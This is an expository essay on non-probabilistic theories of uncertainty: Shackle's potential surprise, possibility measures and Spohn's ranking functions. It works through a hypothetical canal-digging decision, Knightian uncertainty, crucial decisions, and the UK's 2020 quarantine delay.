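# Potential surprise, possibility theory and ranking functions: representing uncertainty without probabilities

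## Probability, expected utility and the alternatives

Potential surprise, possibility measures and ranking functions are three ways of grading how seriously to take an outcome without giving it a probability. Potential surprise is the surprise a person expects to feel if the outcome occurs. A possibility measure grades the outcome from 0 (impossible) to 1 (perfectly possible), and a ranking function measures in whole numbers how firmly a person disbelieves it. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers developed these approaches largely independently and arrived at nearly the same mathematics. All three approaches compete with standard decision theory, in which a rational person gives every outcome a probability and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

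The earliest of the three measures came from the English economist George Lennox Sharman Shackle (1903–1992). He thought that probability applied to repeatable trials, and that the most important decisions are not repeatable. His theory had a real audience around 1950, when, according to Zappia (2008) in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ante-litteram*, it was the only formalised attempt to describe behaviour under uncertainty without probability. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended probability, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became the reference work instead. Shackle's work later received little attention. For *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) searched four journals on risk and safety and found only two papers that mentioned Shackle or his theory, both of which he had written or co-written himself.

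The main dates are these:

- **1949:** Shackle sets out potential surprise in *Expectation in Economics*.
- **1961:** He restates the theory as a numbered list of postulates in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs*.
- **1978:** Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic (a logic for vague terms such as "tall"), proposes possibility measures.
- **1980s onwards:** Didier Dubois and Henri Prade build Zadeh's proposal into possibility theory. Their book on it appears in 1988.
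- **1988:** The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn publishes ranking functions, which he designed to describe how beliefs change.

Spohn recalls in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017) that he noticed only afterwards that his central axiom was already in Shackle's work. The philosophers Nicholas Rescher and L. Jonathan Cohen had also found this structure, for reasoning about counterfactuals and induction. That so many people found it independently suggests that the structure is natural, but doesn't show that uncertainty ought to obey it. Spohn complains that Shackle and the possibility theorists gave little argument for the axiom.

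### The canal

We use one example throughout. A planner decides, once, whether to dig a canal joining two seas. If she digs, the waters mix irreversibly. Digging has four listed outcomes, which are mutually exclusive. Waiting has a payoff of 0.

| Outcome of digging | Payoff | Probability, first version | Probability, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | +100 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
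| s2: small gain | +20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| s3: fisheries decline | −40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| s4: fisheries collapse | −200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

All the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real canal. The payoffs are utilities, which measure how good or bad the planner considers each outcome, rather than amounts of money. For now, we assume the list is complete.

### Additivity and expected utility

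A precise probability is a single number from 0 to 1 for each proposition. The numbers must obey a few axioms. The most important one here is additivity: if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. In the first version, the probability that the fisheries suffer at all (s3 or s4) is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Since the whole list has probability 1, the probability of some gain must be 0.70. If the planner lowers the probability of one outcome, she has to raise the total probability of the others by the same amount.

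Expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(dig) = 0.30 × 100 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.20 × (−40) + 0.10 × (−200) = 30 + 8 − 8 − 20 = +10

Waiting is worth 0, so the planner should dig. The second version moves five percentage points of probability from the large gain to the collapse. The sum becomes 25 + 8 − 8 − 30 = −5, and the planner should wait. An irreversible decision therefore depends on whether the chance of collapse is 10 or 15 percent, and it is fair to ask where either figure came from.

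The +10 also needs interpreting, since no outcome of digging is worth 10. Derbyshire describes an expected value as an average over infinitely many events of the same sort, but the planner has only one canal. Savage's case for expected utility, however, does not depend on repetition. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, trace it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who around 1930 inferred probabilities from a person's willingness to bet. On this view, the planner's probability of collapse is 0.10 if she considers ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the fisheries collapse. Savage then proved that anyone whose preferences among options satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she had one exact probability for each state of the world and maximised expected utility. Much of the later debate is about whether a rational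 person has to accept those axioms.

The calculation also requires the distances between the numbers to mean something, because it multiplies and adds them. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the grades has meaning, as with the finishing places in a race. If the planner's payoffs were merely ordinal, she could write +60 instead of +100 for the large gain, because the four outcomes and waiting would stay in the same order. But the sum in the first version would then be 18 + 8 − 8 − 20 = −2, and waiting would rank above digging. Expected utility therefore needs utilities on an interval scale, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the ratios between differences are not. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a fixed zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense.

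The same issue arises for grades of uncertainty. If "somewhat surprising" and "very surprising" are only ranked, a person may write them as 1 and 2 or as 1 and 50, so any rule that adds or multiplies these numbers is arbitrary. Shackle claimed a ratio scale for potential surprise. Spohn finds Shackle's method of measurement rudimentary because it relies on just noticeable differences in a feeling, and he judges that potential surprise remained ordinal in effect.

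### Risk and uncertainty

Doubts about the planner's probabilities usually start with the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight kept "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from statistics (as with insurance). He used "uncertainty" for cases where we don't, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group to put it in. The canal seems to be a case of uncertainty in this sense, because we have no record of many joined seas from which to estimate how often collapse follows.

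Knight held that when only a single instance is at issue, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. The person turns his confidence in his own opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels towards it as he would towards any other odds. This helps Shackle less than the view people often attribute to Knight, that probabilities are useless in such cases. Knight added that uniqueness is no obstacle if someone can actually calculate the probability, though he thought this rare in business. He also doubted that an intelligent person would treat any single case as wholly isolated, except where his whole fortune or his life was at stake. The canal may be close to that exception.

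Later readers disagree about how far Knight meant to go. Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 work revived the topic, took him to hold that numerical probabilities do not apply to uncertainty. Spohn suspects that Knight called even uncertainty a kind of probability simply because he had no other model. Spohn himself concludes only that risk must follow the probability axioms while uncertainty need not. This leaves room for other measures but does not yet give a reason to prefer them. Shackle seems to have owed Knight very little, since his 1949 book refers to Knight once, in a footnote.

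### Ignorance and even odds

A better reason comes from an example with two coins, which Svetlova and van Elst take from the economist David Schmeidler. Someone has tested one coin at length and found it fair, but nobody knows anything about the other. The tests support a probability of 0.5 for heads on the first coin. Most people also answer 0.5 for the untested coin, since they have no reason to favour either side (Laplace's "principle of indifference"). The same number then represents both knowing that the odds are even and not knowing the odds.

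Dubois (2019), in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, distinguishes uncertainty due to variability in the world, as when a fair coin sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails, from uncertainty due to missing information. Because probabilities are additive, a single number cannot also express the missing information. If the planner has no evidence for either heads or tails, she cannot give both a low probability, since the two must sum to 1.

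Another defect of the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it gives depend on how outcomes are grouped. In the canal example, if the planner knows nothing and spreads her probability evenly over s1 to s4, the chance of harm to the fisheries is 1/2. If she groups s3 and s4 as "harm" and spreads her probability evenly over the three resulting outcomes, the chance is 1/3, although she has learned nothing new.

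Ellsberg showed that many people bet differently when they know the chances than when they don't. Take an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No precise probability fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) to exceed P(red) + P(yellow), so black must be more probable than red. A follower of Savage can reply that these people are making a mistake, and the bets alone don't refute that reply.

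He also has a good reply about the coins. A believer in precise probability has probabilities for each coin's bias as well as for the next toss. If each coin lands heads once, her probability of heads on the next toss stays at about 0.5 for the tested coin. For the untested coin, it rises to 2/3 if she began by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. So her full set of probabilities reflects the difference between the coins, even though the single number 0.5 doesn't. The drawback is that "every bias is equally likely" is itself an exact claim with no evidence behind it, and for the canal there is no series of tosses that would make its influence negligible.

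Another response keeps probability but doesn't require it to be exact. The planner uses the set of all probability functions that her evidence does not exclude. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For the tested coin, both are 0.5. For the untested coin, Svetlova and van Elst mention a range of 45 to 55 percent. That seems narrow for a coin nobody knows anything about, since complete ignorance would be a range from 0 to 1.

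Suppose the planner admits only the two versions in the canal table. The lower probability of collapse is then 0.10 and the upper is 0.15. The lower probability of some gain is 0.65 (from the second version), and the lower probability of harm is 0.30 (from the first). These sum to 0.95 rather than 1, so lower probabilities are not additive, and the missing 0.05 reflects what the evidence leaves open. The upper probability of a proposition is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

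The difficulty returns when she has to choose. Each function in the set gives digging its own expected utility, anywhere from −5 to +10, while waiting stays at 0, so she needs an extra rule. She waits if she judges each option by its worst expected utility and digs if she judges by the best. Spohn remarks that this revives old disputes about choice under uncertainty.

### Disbelief and the lack of belief

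Shackle and Spohn start instead from the distinction between disbelieving a claim and merely not believing it, which ordinary speech tends to blur. Suppose two planners are asked whether they believe that the fisheries will collapse. One has years of surveys that convince her the fish will cope, and the other has never looked into it. Both can truthfully answer no. But the first disbelieves the claim, meaning that she takes it to be false, while the second believes neither that the fisheries will collapse nor that they will survive.

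Distinguishing these cases takes two grades, one for how far a person disbelieves a proposition and one for how far she disbelieves its opposite. In the first postulate of his 1961 list, which Derbyshire reprints, Shackle states that a degree of belief consists of the potential surprise attached to a hypothesis together with that attached to its contradictory. The planner with the surveys gives collapse some positive grade of disbelief and survival zero, while the planner who never looked gives both zero, which Spohn reads as suspended judgement. The two grades can't both be positive, since nobody can consistently take a proposition and its opposite to be false.

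Degrees of disbelief also need not add up to a fixed total, so a person who disbelieves one outcome more need not disbelieve the others less. She can fully believe in only one of several rival outcomes, as Derbyshire points out, but she can fully disbelieve any number of them, provided she does not rule out all of them.

Grades of disbelief also have a drawback. Nobody would be surprised if the untested coin fell heads, or if it fell tails, so both outcomes get zero disbelief. The same is true of the tested coin. The grades can therefore represent ignorance without invented odds, but they cannot record that a person knows the odds are even. Of the representations so far, only lower and upper probabilities distinguish the coins directly, with a range of 0.5 to 0.5 for the tested coin and 0 to 1 for the untested one.

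## Decisions that cannot be repeated

Knowing that a coin is fair is most useful to someone who will toss it many times. Shackle was interested in choices that a person makes only once, above all those he called crucial decisions or crucial experiments. By an experiment he meant any course of action whose result the person does not know beforehand. *The Concept of Degrees of Uncertainty in Keynes, Shackle and Davidson* (Crocco, 2000) quotes two versions of his definition of a crucial decision. In 1956 Shackle wrote that the person cannot rule out that acting "may destroy forever the circumstances in which the choice is made". In 1970 he wrote that a crucial decision cannot be repeated because carrying it out does destroy those circumstances. He also called such experiments self-destructive for this reason.

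The 1956 version depends on what the person believes, and the 1970 version on what actually happens. An investor who wrongly fears that one bad trade will bankrupt her faces a crucial decision only in the 1956 sense. That version suits a theory of choice better, because people can only use their beliefs when they choose. The decision to dig the canal is crucial in both senses, because digging will permanently mix the waters and the planner knows this.

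Shackle described the opposite kind of experiment as divisible and seriable. An experiment is divisible if it consists of many similar trials whose results the person takes together. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, gives the example of a long run of coin tosses, where the ratio of heads to tails is near 50:50 and will be about the same in a future run. An experiment is seriable if it is a single event that someone can put into a series with others like it, as an insurer does with claims. Writers don't distinguish sharply between the two words, and Derbyshire (2026) applies both to rolls of a die and to pooled insurance claims.

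Suppose the planner also looks after a harbour that silts up every winter. A thirty-year dredging programme is divisible, because it consists of thirty similar jobs. A single dredging is seriable, because she can compare it with other years and other harbours. Neither is crucial, because the silt comes back and restores the earlier circumstances. The canal is neither divisible nor seriable. Digging half of it doesn't test the effects of joining the seas on a smaller scale, and the joining can't be repeated once the waters have mixed.

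The word "same" in the definition is imprecise. Derbyshire remarks that people can marry several times, but never in the same circumstances. No two coin tosses happen in the same circumstances either, if we describe them finely enough, and Shackle himself allowed the conditions to vary somewhat within a series. So the circumstances only have to be similar enough for us to learn something about the next result from earlier ones, which is a matter of degree. It also depends on how we describe the decision. Nobody has joined these two seas before, but if we describe the decision as letting foreign species into a body of water, people have done it often.

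### Irreversibility, Knightian uncertainty and non-ergodicity

A decision is crucial if it cannot be made again in the same circumstances. It always leaves some lasting change, even when the act itself is reversible. A shop that tries a surprise price cut can restore the old price next week, but it can't surprise its rivals in the same way again. An irreversible act is not necessarily crucial. A forester who fells an oak can't put it back, but if he has ten thousand more, he can fell another tomorrow.

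Derbyshire partly conflates these in his main business example, the oil company Shell's decision to cut its production capacity around the oil crises of the 1970s. He calls the decision crucial because Shell could not run a series of trials and because refining capacity is hard to adjust, but the second reason only makes a mistake expensive to reverse. His other example, a government's choice of which weapons system to build, fits the definition better. Building one system prompts the government's enemies to build something in response, so it will never again face the strategic situation in which it chose.

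Knightian uncertainty depends on what a person knows, and a decision is crucial because of its effects, so either can occur without the other. Someone who bets a dollar on whether a distant moon has life faces Knightian uncertainty, because she has no group of similar moons from which to estimate the odds, but the bet changes almost nothing. Someone who stakes everything she owns on one roll of a fair die knows the odds exactly, but her decision is crucial because if she loses, she can never make that bet again.

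The economist Paul Davidson borrowed the term "non-ergodicity" from the theory of random processes. Crocco explains it by comparing a process's time average, taken over one indefinitely long run, with its space average, taken over all possible runs at one moment. In an ergodic process the two are equal, so past data are a safe guide to the future. Davidson held that important economic events are mostly non-ergodic, that crucial decisions are one of the main reasons, and that past data are then not a reliable guide.

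Non-ergodicity, Davidson's concept, is a property of a process, and a process can have it even if nobody makes a decision. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag that holds one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever. In any one run the proportion of heads is either 1 or 0, while across all possible runs it is 1/2 at every toss. The process is therefore non-ergodic, although all its probabilities are exact and the first toss is enough to predict all the others. So non-ergodicity does not by itself show that probabilities are missing or that past data are useless.

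### The argument from non-repetition

Shackle's case against probability for crucial decisions comes down to this:

1. A probability summarises the results of repeated trials.
2. A crucial decision has no repeats, and nobody can pool it with other decisions.
3. So no probability can guide a crucial decision.

The conclusion could mean that there is no probability, because without trials there is no ratio to calculate. Or it could mean that even a known probability is useless, because it describes a series of trials and the person will get only one result.

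The claim that known probabilities are useless for a decision made only once is hard to accept. Suppose a patient can have one of two operations. Surgeons have performed both thousands of times on patients like her. 90 percent survived the first, and 60 percent survived the second. It would be strange to tell her that these records are irrelevant because she will have the operation only once.

Peter Earl and Bruce Littleboy, in their 2014 book on Shackle, contend that simple thought experiments can test whether probability is relevant to single cases. Callahan (2015), in *Logical, psychological, and normative theories of choice under uncertainty*, objects that they are really imagining how people would respond, and points out that how people reason is a different question from how they should reason. Likewise, nearly everyone would choose the first operation, but that doesn't prove them right.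 The better reason to choose it is that the records are evidence about how patients like her fare under each operation, and she has no better evidence about her own case.

So the argument has to rely on there being no probability at all.

### Whether probability needs repetition

Only frequency-based probabilities require repeated trials. The betting approach of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage lets the planner assign a probability to collapse without considering other canals. Derbyshire reports that supporters of this approach gave Shackle the same reply in the 1950s. Zappia (2014) writes in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ahead of its time* that Shackle refused to see that his critics were using this newer, subjective notion of probability.

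*On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (Zappia, 2022) describes another, earlier account, which John Maynard Keynes gave in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, a probability is the degree of belief in a conclusion that the evidence makes rational. He thought that many such probabilities have no number and that some pairs cannot even be ranked. Other pairs can be ranked without counting past cases. Given black clouds, for example, rain is more probable than rain together with hail. Likewise, the planner can be sure that a collapse of the fisheries is at least as probable as a collapse that also ruins the ports, though she has never experienced either.

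So the premise that probabilities summarise repeated trials is true of only one kind of probability. Derbyshire more or less concedes this, granting that an analyst may well be able to assign a subjective probability to a unique event. He replies that this probability would still rest on what she knows now, whereas Shackle wanted people to imagine new possibilities. That may be a good point, but it concerns incomplete lists of outcomes rather than repetition.

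Repetition matters for checking probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, we can see whether about ten of them happen. Her estimate for the canal could be one of the hundred. If about ten did happen, we would have some reason to trust her, but this could not show that her estimate for the canal was right.

### Pooling unlike decisions

Derbyshire says that crucial decisions cannot be pooled by any means, even across all the people and organisations that face them. If pooling means calculating a frequency from near-identical cases, he is right by definition. But people who make many different decisions can pool their gains and losses.

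Take the first version of the canal, which has an expected utility of +10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 10, is

0.30 × 90² + 0.40 × 10² + 0.20 × 50² + 0.10 × 210² = 7,380

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this, or about 86, which is far larger than the canal's average payoff of 10. Now suppose that the planner faces 100 decisions over her career, about quite different things but independent of one another and each with the same average and spread as the canal. If their payoffs add up, the expected total is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The spread grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is √100 × 86 = 860. Her chance of ending above zero is about 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for the canal alone. With 400 decisions it is about 99 percent. A planner who follows the averages will probably do well overall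 even though she never faces the same choice twice.

This reply fails when one decision can end the series. Suppose that a collapse of the fisheries would leave the country too poor to attempt anything else. If each decision carries a 10 percent chance of ruin like this, the chance of getting through ten of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A good average over the series means little to a planner who will probably be ruined before completing it. Shackle's point is strong here, and it is close to the exception that Knight made for a man's whole fortune or his life.

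The reply also fails when one decision is much larger than all the others. If we multiply the canal's payoffs by 100, their spread is about 8,590. Adding the 100 ordinary decisions raises the total spread to only about 8,630, so they barely offset a disaster.

These cases refute the argument that the planner should go by the average because it comes out well in the long run, but they don't rule out using probabilities. We needed probabilities to work out that she had only a 35 percent chance of getting through. Someone who accepts Savage's axioms also has a different reason to maximise expected utility, which applies to ruinous decisions too.

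A decision can also be broken down in more than one way. Joining the seas has no earlier trials, but there may be records from other waters of how much the salinity changes, which species cross, and how the fish respond to new predators. Crocco makes a related point with an example about forecasting rain. An alien arriving on Earth receives fifty years of figures for pressure, temperature and rain, along with today's readings. Since he doesn't know how pressure relates to rain, he can't form a probability. A professor of climatology with the same series but an incomplete set of readings for today faces much less uncertainty. The example overstates the alien's difficulty a little, since he could look for correlations in the figures. Still, it shows that understanding how something works can make up for missing observations.

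Shackle would not have counted this as knowledge, because he thought knowledge had to be certain. Crocco replies that a person must already know something about what is realistic to grade outcomes by how surprising they are. The economist Jochen Runde made much the same objection to Davidson, who also treated knowledge and uncertainty as all or nothing. If Crocco and Runde are right, crucial decisions involve different degrees of uncertainty, as Shackle's own measure requires.

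### Acts that change the world

Crucial decisions might seem to cause a further problem because they change the world that the probabilities describe. Derbyshire says that such a decision removes some possibilities, adds new ones and alters the rest, whereas the standard approach assumes that the possibilities are only updated over time.

A model can allow for this by giving each outcome a probability conditional on each act. Write P(s | a) for the probability of outcome s if the planner takes act a, and u(s, a) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the act is then

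EU(a) = sum over all outcomes s of P(s | a) × u(s, a)

The canal table already works like this, since it gives the probability of each outcome if she digs. If digging deletes an outcome, its probability given digging is 0. If digging creates an outcome, its probability is positive given digging and 0 given waiting. If digging only alters how likely an outcome is, its probability is positive in both cases but different. Every chess move destroys the position in which it is made, but players can still judge their chances after each possible move.

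Other people's reactions make the results of a crucial decision harder to predict. A regulator who tightens the rules for banks has to predict how the banks will get round them, while the banks try to predict what the regulator will do. Derbyshire compares this with a contest that Keynes described, in which the prize goes to those who pick the face that the average entrant finds prettiest, so everyone has to guess what everyone else will guess. A model of a crucial decision must include such reactions, which makes it difficult to build but doesn't make conditional probabilities meaningless.

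Outcomes that the act itself creates are harder to handle. Before anyone digs a canal between two seas, nobody can have observed the mixed water, so the planner has to rely on theory and on partly similar cases. Mixing the waters might also cause something nobody has thought of, such as an algal bloom that neither sea could support alone. The model can't include such an outcome, because conditional probabilities can only be assigned to outcomes that someone can describe in advance.

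### Learning from a single trial

The other remaining difficulty is that a crucial decision gives no second trial to learn from. If the planner misjudges the cost of dredging the harbour, she finds out in the first few years and adjusts, so her first estimate doesn't have to be good. But she cannot dig the canal as a trial to find out whether the chance of collapse is 10 or 15 percent.

She would see the outcome only after deciding, and even then it would be weak evidence about which version of the canal table is right. Suppose she considers the two versions equally likely. If the fisheries collapse, her probability for the second version should rise from 0.50 to 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.60. If they survive, it should fall to 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 0.49.

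Because a crucial decision cannot be repeated, there is good reason to distrust a precise probability for it, but that does not justify preferring potential surprise. A canal planner who grades collapse as "very surprising" has no second canal on which to correct that grade either. If her choice depends on the grade, she is in the same position as someone who doesn't know whether to write a probability of 0.10 or 0.15. A coarser scale might save her from false precision, but it doesn't follow from the decision being unrepeatable that the scale would help her choose well.

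### The UK's delayed quarantine

Derbyshire uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how probabilistic thinking can cause harm. When the virus reached the UK in early 2020, the government tried to model how it would spread before imposing a strict quarantine. The models underestimated R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, so cases doubled faster than the government expected. Critics blame this for a two-week delay. Derbyshire regards the delay as a crucial decision. The government did impose a quarantine later, but by then it had lost the chance to contain the outbreak with minimal harm.

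He cites an estimate, from a *British Medical Journal* news report on the official inquiry, that a quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. Because infections grow exponentially, he reasons, a two-week delay may have caused many more than 50,000 deaths. The larger figure is his extrapolation and deserves less weight. Both figures are also awkward for his argument, because nobody could run March 2020 again with an earlier quarantine, so any estimate of the lives lost has to come from a model of how the virus would have spread.

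The delay roughly fits the definition of a crucial decision. It was less isolated than the canal decision, because other governments faced a similar choice within the same few weeks and earlier epidemics had left records. But the error Derbyshire describes was relying on poorly supported early estimates of R. A better probabilistic model would have treated R as uncertain, which makes a large difference when growth is exponential.

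Suppose, as a made-up example, that cases double every 3 days or every 6 days, and each is equally likely. Over a two-week delay, cases grow about 25-fold at the faster rate and 5-fold at the slower one, so the expected growth is about 15-fold. An analyst who assumes the average doubling time of 4.5 days gets less than 9-fold. The faster rate accounts for most of the expected growth, so an analyst who keeps the uncertainty in the calculation has a stronger reason to act early than one who uses a single best guess. The analyst should also count the growth in cases during the delay as a drawback of waiting to collect data.

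So the case is mainly evidence against a poor model and against waiting for it. Derbyshire suggests that potential surprise might have led the government to quarantine at once, because it directs attention to the worst plausible outcome. That's possible, but the worst plausible outcome of a strict quarantine, in lost output, was also alarming, and he acknowledges that Shackle never directly addressed how to compare losses measured in different units. This is also only one case, chosen after its outcome was known. A fair test would include outbreaks that looked just as frightening early on but then subsided.

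How people react to probabilities is a better argument for Derbyshire's side. In the 2016 paper, Derbyshire cites Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, who recalled that Shell's planners deliberately left probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s because people lost interest in examining any future given a low probability, however damaging it might be. If officials reacted the same way in early 2020, a better estimate of R might not have made them look hard at the fast case.

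## Potential surprise as a measure of disbelief

Shackle asked how surprising an outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. By his own account, he had the beginnings of this idea in the summer of 1937, and he developed it in several articles before the 1949 book. Earl and Littleboy (2014) add in *Potential Surprise and Choice* that the key insight came to him at the kitchen sink.

Derbyshire explains that a person judging an outcome imagines it occurring while she still sees the world as she does today, and looks for obstacles to it rather than causes. If the canal planner can find nothing that would prevent a collapse of the fisheries, collapse has zero potential surprise, even if she has no evidence in its favour. If she finds a lot that would prevent it, its potential surprise is high. Boardman (2026), in *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition*, describes this as an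 almost forgotten attempt to link surprise with judgements about what is possible.

### Shackle's postulates

Shackle's 1961 list has nine postulates, from which he derived eight theorems. A hypothesis is any suggested answer to a question, such as "the fisheries will collapse", and its contradictory is the claim that this answer will turn out to be wrong. Rival hypotheses are mutually exclusive answers to the same question. A set of rivals is exhaustive if the person feels certain that the true answer will fall under one of them. If y(A) stands for the potential surprise of A, the postulates amount to this:

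1. A person's degree of belief in A has two parts, y(A) and y(not A).
2. Grades run from zero to an absolute maximum, which means that she rejects the hypothesis completely.
3. She disbelieves A and B equally only if y(A) = y(B) and y(not A) = y(not B).
4. If any one of several rival hypotheses would make A true, y(A) is the smallest of their grades.
5. Every member of an exhaustive set of rivals can have zero potential surprise.
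6. y(not A) is the smallest grade among A's rivals.
7. Let b be the grade that B would have if y(A) were zero. Whatever y(A) actually is, y(B) is at most the larger of b and y(A).
8. A and "not A" together form an exhaustive set.
9. At least one member of an exhaustive set has zero potential surprise.

The eighth and ninth postulates imply that a person cannot disbelieve both a hypothesis and its negation. The hypothesis with zero potential surprise can be the residual hypothesis, which covers any outcome not on the list, but we still assume that the canal list is complete.

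The economist Donald Katzner later reduced most of this to three conditions, which Kwak sets out in *A Functional Representation of Potential Surprise Ordering*. Grades lie between 0 and 1, "A or B" has the smaller of the grades of A and B, and at least one member of an exhaustive set has grade 0. Grade 0 means "perfectly possible", and grade 1 means "perfectly impossible".

Spohn (2013), in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, objects that under every rule for changing beliefs, a proposition that reaches maximum potential surprise stays there whatever the person learns, so he would reserve the maximum for contradictions. Probability 0 has the same drawback. A follower of Shackle could answer that "impossible" only describes how things look at present, but would then have to explain how the degree of surprise falls when the evidence changes.

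### The canal in grades of surprise

Suppose the planner gives the four outcomes of digging these grades:

| Outcome of digging | Potential surprise | In words |
|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 0.3 | slightly surprising |
| s2: small gain | 0 | perfectly possible |
| s3: fisheries decline | 0.4 | somewhat surprising |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 0.8 | very surprising |

These numbers are as made up as the probabilities were. They add up to 1.5, but the total means nothing.

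To grade "some harm to the fisheries", the planner takes the smaller of the grades for decline and collapse:

y(s3 or s4) = min(0.4, 0.8) = 0.4

The contradictory is "no harm", which would be true if either gain occurred:

y(s1 or s2) = min(0.3, 0) = 0

So she disbelieves harm to degree 0.4 and doesn't disbelieve its contradictory at all. In other words, she believes, to degree 0.4, that digging will not harm the fisheries. The same method gives a verdict on other propositions:

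| Proposition | Its surprise | Surprise of its contradictory | The planner's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 0 | 0.3 | believes it to degree 0.3 |
| Some gain | 0 | 0.4 | believes it to degree 0.4 |
| Some harm | 0.4 | 0 | disbelieves it to degree 0.4 |
| Collapse | 0.8 | 0 | disbelieves it to degree 0.8 |

The first two rows show why Shackle wanted two grades. A small gain and "some gain" are both perfectly possible, but she believes the second more firmly because she would be more surprised if it were false. If she decided that a large gain was also perfectly possible, she would stop believing that the gain will be small, since neither size would surprise her, but she would still believe in some gain to degree 0.4.

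Derbyshire is nearly right that how far a person disbelieves one outcome never affects how far she disbelieves any other. The planner can raise her disbelief in collapse from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing the others. But if she comes to disbelieve the small gain, the only outcome with zero disbelief, then under the ninth postulate she must lower her disbelief in one of the others to zero.

All these calculations only compare grades. If she squares every grade, decline becomes 0.16, collapse becomes 0.64 and harm becomes 0.16, but her beliefs and their order stay the same. An ordinal scale with a fixed zero and maximum is therefore enough for the postulates, although Shackle claimed that his scale was more than ordinal.

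### Why the smaller grade?

Two requirements lead to the rule for "or". First, harm can't be more surprising than decline, because a decline would itself be harm. The same holds for collapse, so the grade of harm is at most the smaller of their two grades. Second, someone who disbelieves A and disbelieves B should also disbelieve "A or B". Spohn points out that she might not if the grade of "A or B" could be lower than the smaller of the grades of A and B. If this requirement holds for everything she disbelieves to at least a given degree, whatever that degree is, the grade of "A or B" must be exactly the smaller one.

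Kwak, in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, gives another reason not to add grades, that only one of several rival outcomes can occur in the single course of time. This reason is not enough on its own, because only one face of a die can land upwards and yet the probabilities of the faces can be added.

Spohn's argument is better, but its second requirement is doubtful when many small risks accumulate. Suppose that digging could harm the fisheries in twenty unrelated ways, each of which the planner grades at 0.4. By Shackle's rule, the grade of "at least one of them happens" is also 0.4, so she still believes that none will. If each had a probability of 5 percent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. She could avoid the mistake by refusing to disbelieve each of the twenty, but the postulates don't require this. This is a serious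 weakness for a project that can fail in many independent ways.

The rule does have an advantage for describing what people believe outright. Spohn notes that high probability can't define belief, because someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B", but the probabilities of A and B can both be above a threshold while that of "A and B" is below it. This can't happen with grades of disbelief, because the grade of "not A or not B" is the smaller of the grades of "not A" and "not B", which are both positive. So when the planner believes several things, she also believes that they are all true together, but for the same reason she can't represent twenty small risks as adding up to a large one.

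### Total ignorance

A planner who knows nothing about the canal except the list of outcomes can give all four zero potential surprise. The negation of each outcome then also has zero, so she suspends judgement about which outcome will follow. If she merges decline and collapse into "harm", harm has zero too. Unlike her even spread of probability, this assignment doesn't depend on how she groups the outcomes.

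A uniform probability of 1/4 for each outcome makes "no collapse" three times as probable as collapse, so it is not neutral in this way. Kwak repeats Shackle's argument that no additive probability can avoid this kind of imbalance when there are more than two rivals. Each outcome would need probability 1/2 to be exactly as plausible as its negation, and the probabilities of the four outcomes would then add up to 2.

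A supporter of probability might reply that the imbalance is reasonable because "no collapse" covers three of the four listed outcomes, but that count again depends on how someone drew up the list. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, there is wide agreement that surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what she observes. Shackle's zeros also fit this account, since a planner with no expectation has nothing for the outcome to conflict with.

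However, the zeros give her very little basis for comparing propositions. Any proposition that is neither certain nor impossible given the list has the same pair of grades, so she finds "one of the first three outcomes" no more credible than collapse.

### "And", and the grade that Shackle left undefined

For two hypotheses together, Shackle took the larger of two grades. Spohn gives his rule as

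y(A and B) = max(y(A), y(B given A))

where y(B given A) is the surprise that B would cause if A had turned out to be true. Suppose the planner also worries that the ports will go bankrupt. She grades bankruptcy at 0.5 if the fisheries decline. Since a decline has grade 0.4, "decline and bankruptcy" has grade max(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5.

One of Shackle's theorems combines this with the rule for "or" to grade bankruptcy itself. The planner grades each route to bankruptcy and takes the smallest result:

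| Outcome | Its surprise | Surprise of bankruptcy given the outcome | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large gain | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| s2: small gain | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s3: decline | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s4: collapse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Bankruptcy therefore has grade 0.5, by way of a decline in the fisheries.

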